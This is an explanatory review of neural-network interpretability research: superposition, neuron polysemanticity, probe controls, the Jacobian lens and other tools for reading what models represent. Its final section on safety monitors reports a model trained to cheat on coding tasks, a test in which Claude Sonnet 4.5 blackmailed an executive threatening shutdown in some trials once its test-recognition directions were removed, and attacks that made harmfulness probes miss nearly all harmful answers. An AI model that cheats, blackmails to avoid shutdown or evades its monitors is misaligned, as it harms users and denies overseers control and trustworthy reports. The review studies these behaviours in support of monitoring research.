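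Representing a curve as a set of separate items can leave out how the items are arranged. With one item per month, the code identifies the month but omits the angles between items, which contain the order of the year. Someone who reads only a list of active items could miss that the model represents a circle. Bhalla and colleagues examine this problem in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026), where SAE stands for sparse autoencoder.

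It is hard to regard dictionary items as a fixed set of indivisible parts that every good method should find, because they depend on the size of the dictionary and on the penalty as well as on the network. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but this would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting the word to properties that people understand would rule out discovering unfamiliar ones. They provisionally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

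Even with a correct dictionary, some connections between features would serve no purpose. Suppose a later neuron reads feature 1 of the pentagon by taking the dot product with that feature's direction. Because the directions overlap, the neuron also picks up feature 2 with a weight of 0.31, and a diagram of the connections between features would include that link. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such links interference weights and have come to regard them as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, beyond its response to one particular input.

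### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort had started from a misreading. He had helped make the original case for polysemantic neurons as a co-author of *Zoom In*. Looking again at the cat-and-car neuron, he concluded that it detects V shapes, which appear in both the pointed outline of a cat's face and the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. These extra cases matter because finding a property that also fits new pictures is much harder than finding one that two kinds of picture share after the fact.

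Cammarata attributes the other mixtures in InceptionV1 mostly to its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100 percent became so after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Since the number of neurons did not grow, this result is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of superposition, in which a network mixes unrelated things because it has too few neurons.

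For most of the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one feature and then comes to detect related ones too. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr" there too. The idea has a precedent in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which describes a neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man.

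In a random sample of 500 neurons from the language model GPT-2 XL, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. In 2023, when he worked on the same model at OpenAI, the figure was 1.7 percent of all 307,200 neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons had one main function, often with smaller related ones, and about 7 percent had two related functions. Nobody yet understands the other 2 to 4 percent.

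In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7 to 90 percent. The models and the tests both differ. The 2023 project checked whether a language model could predict a neuron's activations from a short written explanation, which is stricter than asking whether the neuron has one main meaning. The Qwen figure also counts "poles" instead of neurons. Neurons in such models multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as a separate pole. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one meaning each. With 500 neurons, the sampling error of the GPT-2 XL figure is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

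IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection has force because a chain of offshoots can connect almost anything if it can be any length and each link only has to resemble the one before. A neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" has a history that makes sense, but someone who sees it activate still has to work out which of the two activated it.

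He also worries that we may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that we understand all of it. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The essay does not solve this problem. If meaning lies in combinations of neurons, a list with one description per neuron is incomplete even when every description is correct.

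Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and he revised it after it first appeared. The technical paper he promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in MLP layers are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". They sort each neuron's activity into modes according to the circuits it takes part in, and test their descriptions in several ways, such as using them to predict when the neuron will be active. Rare extra modes still occur, as in a neuron for Colorado that occasionally stands for tornadoes. They also compare neurons with random directions, the kind of control needed in light of the results on random transformers.

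In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the Gospels. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is John's. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is better evidence of whether neurons serve a single purpose than a count of coherent-looking inputs, because a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector. If it served two unrelated purposes, it should often add something irrelevant along with what is needed.

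Even if Cammarata is right and every neuron is clean, superposition would remain, because the neurons of all the layers write to the same residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons share a stream of 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. Some of them surely write nearly the same thing, and few are strongly active at once. But if even one in a hundred had a meaning of its own, the stream would have to hold about twice as many features as it has dimensions, so their directions would have to overlap. The essay and the studies that followed it address whether the neurons themselves mix unrelated concepts, and they have considerably weakened the older view on that question.

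## What do extracted features show about what a model has learned?

A feature that researchers extract from a network may be something the network computes with, or only something that a classifier can recover from the activations. One can order the evidence by how much it rules out:

1. A probe can decode the property from the activations.
2. The probe does better than it does with arbitrary labels, or with the activations of an untrained network.
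3. Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour as predicted.
4. The change also has the predicted effect on new kinds of input.

### What can a probe learn by itself?

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech from a language model's activations with 97 percent accuracy. The activations may encode whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, which the model has computed from context. Or they may encode little more than which word is present, and the probe may have memorised the tag each word usually has.

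Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb and "run" always as a number. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference in accuracy between the real task and this control task is the probe's selectivity. These are the results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

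| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden neurons | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden neurons | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags may come from memorising. The control also complicates comparisons between layers. Layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity, perhaps because a probe can recognise individual words more easily in layer 1.

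Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task simply memorises each word's tag, since "love" has the same tag in every sentence, whereas real language requires context. Selectivity can also conflict with other evidence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that reads out parts of speech by prompting the language model got about 74 percent of the random tags right. This made it seem the least selective method, but another test in the study suggested the opposite. Because the activations identify the word, and the word determines its random tag, a high score on the control task may not be due to the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a message can convey the labels to someone who already has the activations.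 This measure reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

A probe's control must be able to use the same shortcuts as the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers copy it into a run without such reasoning. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

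### Changing the board inside an Othello network

Othello is a board game in which two players place discs and flip each other's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. A probe with a hidden layer could still read the contents of each square from the transformer with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2 percent on a network with random weights, so most of what it read from the trained network was a result of training.

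Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white seemed to fail, with errors above 20 percent. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that these probes failed because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when the product mt is 1, and no linear probe can compute this product from m and t, as with colour and shape in the rectangle of berries. A linear probe for m was about 99 percent accurate.

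To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a flipped disc. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. For altered boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the answers for these boards, so this is evidence of the fourth kind.

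The result does not show how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) finds many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. A network can therefore have a usable representation of the board even if it computes the parts separately.

### Why the largest directions need not be the most important

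Principal components and two-dimensional plots display the directions with the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether variance reflects importance. They trained networks to compute several features of the same input, some simple and some harder, such as one that depended on the sum of four binary inputs. Even after the networks had learned all the features, simpler or earlier-learned ones took up more of the variance. A feature's share also depended on how common it was in the data and where it came in an output sequence.

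As with the greenhouse readings, the leading components can omit something a task needs. Suppose a layer encodes three yes-or-no properties on separate axes, as 3 or −3, 2 or −2, and 1 or −1. Their variances are 9, 4 and 1, so a plot of the first two components shows 93 percent of the variance but omits the third property. The points would form neat clusters, with no sign that a property was missing. But a later neuron can multiply the three coordinates by ⅓, ½ and 1, so all three properties affect it equally.

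Comparing networks with linear CKA has the same weakness, because directions with little variance hardly affect the measure. Lampinen and colleagues warn that these biases could also distort comparisons between networks and brains.

*Representation biases* (2025) examines why the two features differ in variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it, so learning order explains only part of the difference. Another possible factor is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. A feature's variance is therefore poor evidence of how important it is or whether the network's answers depend on it.

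### Concepts that a model is ready to name

A study from Anthropic in July 2026 combines most of these questions in a large language model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the residual stream that make Claude models more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Let h be the residual stream at some layer. They calculated how small changes in h affect the final residual stream at the same and later positions, and averaged the derivatives over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score for each word is the corresponding entry of

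W(Jh)

where W is the model's own output matrix. They call this the Jacobian lens. If J changed nothing, this would be the logit lens described earlier, which applies W directly to h. Suppose that a middle layer writes "spider" along one axis and later layers move it to another. The logit lens would look for the word along the wrong axis, while J corrects for the move.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

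Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, considers a simpler explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital" without ever identifying France. Swapping the country would then be the same as swapping the answer. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests two separate steps. Nanda replicated the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but the two swaps worked about equally well there on some prompts, so the simpler explanation may hold in some cases.

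The study also provides a real case in which a part of the activations with little variance had a large effect on the output. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of these word directions can produce. For a typical concept, the part inside the J-space holds only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the part outside. This comparison favours the J-space for two reasons. The researchers had chosen these directions for their effect on the output, and they rescaled both parts to the same size. A part with 6.5 percent of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole, so it was enlarged much more than the rest. The result is good evidence that a direction with little variance can matter a great deal, but it does not measure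 how much each part contributes under normal conditions.

Another experiment shows that a model can use a decodable feature for some tasks but not others. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" regardless of the task. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" feature with "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Anyone who says that a model "uses" a feature therefore has to specify the task.

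Other work on the lens is less favourable or more limited:

- An informal post by a self-described beginner, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the logit lens predicted the next token better at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 model and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. These models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on them.
- *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found the Jacobian lens more useful for reading the activations of Minerva-7B than for changing its behaviour, though the test of changes used only 25 prompts.
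- Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens mathematically and conclude that it mainly captures predictions a short distance ahead about a few concepts.

Counting the active directions also does not give the number of ideas, because many of the roughly 25 that are typically active at once are related. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words at any point. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that the 25 may be facets of a single state of mind. They helped develop the theory of human consciousness from which the paper they discuss takes the term "global workspace", and they see both close parallels and important differences between the model and the brain.

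### Right answers from unexpected features

A network can classify images correctly without using the properties people would use. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96 percent of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose the shape only 22 percent of the time. Training the same architecture on images with randomised textures raised that figure to 81 percent, so the preference for texture came more from the data than from the architecture.

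The finding does not hold for all current models. In 2023, Google's ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, chose the shape 87 percent of the time. A 2024 study by Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that, in models that handle both images and text, changing only the prompt could move the share of shape choices between 49 and 72 percent. Tom Burgert and colleagues disputed the original interpretation in 2025, arguing that a forced choice between conflicting cues does not measure how much a network relies on each. When they removed one cue at a time, ImageNet networks depended mostly on local shape, such as small contours, rather than texture.

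Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that useful features can be invisible to people. They changed each CIFAR-10 photograph very slightly so that a trained network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, a picture of a dog labelled "ship" still looked like a dog. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real ships. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they help classify normal images but small changes can reverse them.

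It is unclear how general these features are. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that they were of little use to networks that learn without labels. But networks are still vulnerable to tiny changes in images. In a 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, a network trained to resist such changes classified about 74 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, while human accuracy levelled off at about 90 percent. A clear "dog" feature that predicts the right label may therefore depend on something other than what its name suggests. Researchers can find out what it depends on only with tests that separate the possible cues.

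### Can equal outputs hide disordered internals?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that ordinary training often produces "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled if properties that should be independent affect one another.

A network that draws a face by calculating the brightness at each horizontal position x could place the eyes in two ways. It could compute the distance from the middle, |x|, and draw an eye wherever this distance is 2, or it could use separate sets of neurons for an eye at 2 and an eye at −2. Both methods produce the same picture. But changing the 2 to a 3 moves both eyes outwards with the first method and only one eye with the second, which makes the face lopsided.

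Kumar and colleagues made this comparison with real networks that each draw a single image. Three of these, for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks of the same design to draw the same three images. The trained networks produced nearly the same outputs with different hidden neurons. In the Picbreeder skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth without altering the rest of the face. In the trained network, such changes mostly distorted the image in ways that didn't match any of its parts.

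*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem in causal terms, noting that two representations can match on all the usual data but differ once someone intervenes. A probe could find eye position in both face networks, so the first two kinds of evidence would not distinguish them.

The main objection is that training a network to draw one picture does not reward shared representations. As described earlier, Johnston and Fusi found that training on many tasks at once favours orderly representations, and large language models are trained on far more tasks. Llama 3.1 8B also uses at least partly shared arithmetic for months, weekdays and hours. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found more mixed results when they exchanged single concepts, such as France for China, in 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. If the model had one shared representation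 of France, the same exchange should change its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The exchanges produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Country names worked best and numbers worst. Some failures may come from an inaccurate lens, so they do not prove that the representations are fractured. The hypothesis is well supported for the three pictures but mostly untested in large models.

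### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Good predictions can also come from the wrong rule. Suppose a planet moves around a circle by 60 degrees a day. Its next position is always its current position minus its previous one. After (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the rule gives (−0.5, 0.87), which is correct. For any other angle, the rule is

next = 2 cos(angle) × current − previous

A model could estimate the angle from the first few positions and predict the rest of the orbit. But this rule implies that the pull towards the sun grows with distance, as with a spring, whereas gravity weakens. It also treats every orbit separately, so it misses that, by Newton's law, a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to go around it.

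Vafa and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether a model had learned more than this kind of rule. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it on a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that already represents Newtonian mechanics should generalise from a few examples, since the force depends only on the masses and the distance. They call this test an inductive bias probe because it shows which patterns a model relies on when data are scarce.

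The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions of the size of the force, using several samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and some of the formulas did not include distance. The same search found the correct law when they applied it to a predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

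They also used the method on Othello, and found that the models generalised mainly according to which moves were legal next. When a model had to reconstruct the board after a little further training, it could get the discs wrong and still produce a board with the right legal moves. The earlier experiments with altered boards also scored only the legal moves, so they are consistent with this result, but they are weaker evidence for a complete internal board than they first appear.

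One reply is that the training set-up was at fault. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers to predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the inputs. These models learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When the researchers also limited the models to the most recent positions, the models represented forces. A model given a long history can fit the whole orbit, but when it has only a few recent positions, it is useful to calculate how the motion is changing. Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's mechanics, but a model that predicts well has not necessarily done so.

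An inductive bias probe measures what a model can easily apply to a new task, so a model might represent a force and still fail the probe because further training does not draw on that representation. Vafa and colleagues answer that the measure is useful in practice because models that did better on it also learned new tasks better when those tasks depended on the same underlying laws.

### What can a safety monitor rely on?

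Researchers hope to use internal features to detect deception or other harmful intentions that a model's text does not reveal. In a 2025 study, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and detected between 95 and 99 percent of deceptive responses in their tests, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats. They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

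The number of false alarms is one reason. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a monitor with these rates catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are correct. Those alarms can still help in choosing which responses to examine more closely, but they are not enough to justify blocking a response or concluding that a model is deceptive.

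A change in the inputs can make the monitor fail even if its feature is real. Suppose a layer encodes deception (1 or −1) on one axis and fiction (1 or −1) on another. If all the deceptive training examples are role-play and all the honest ones are factual, a probe learns to add the two coordinates. A lie in an ordinary coding task and an honest piece of fiction then both score 0, so the probe can't tell them apart. A cross-condition test would reveal this problem if it included types of deception absent from the training examples, but high accuracy on new role-play would not.

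The Jacobian lens does not need examples of deception, so it avoids this mistake. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. Just as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which rarely appeared in a normal model. It showed nothing unusual on requests unrelated to coding. The words also appeared after training on documents about cheating, before the model had practised cheating itself. They may therefore partly reflect those documents, and a monitor that treated them as proof of intent could be wrong.

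Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of trials in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it tried blackmail in 13 of the 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refused in most trials, often on ethical grounds.

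Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. The lens works best for concepts with a one-word name, and a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the continuation of the Spanish passage did. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses to test during an investigation. Finding nothing suspicious with the lens is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

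Deliberate evasion is harder to handle than an accidental change in the inputs. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. They could often reduce the detection rate of harmfulness probes from 100 percent to zero while 90 percent of their attacks still worked.

Training can change the monitored features too. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask it to reflect. In tests without interruptions, words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the J-space, and a score for dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the new directions raised the score to 0.22, which shows that they caused most of the improvement. If training can add concepts to the J-space, it might also remove the ones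 a monitor is meant to detect. A monitor therefore needs new tests, including interventions, after each round of training.
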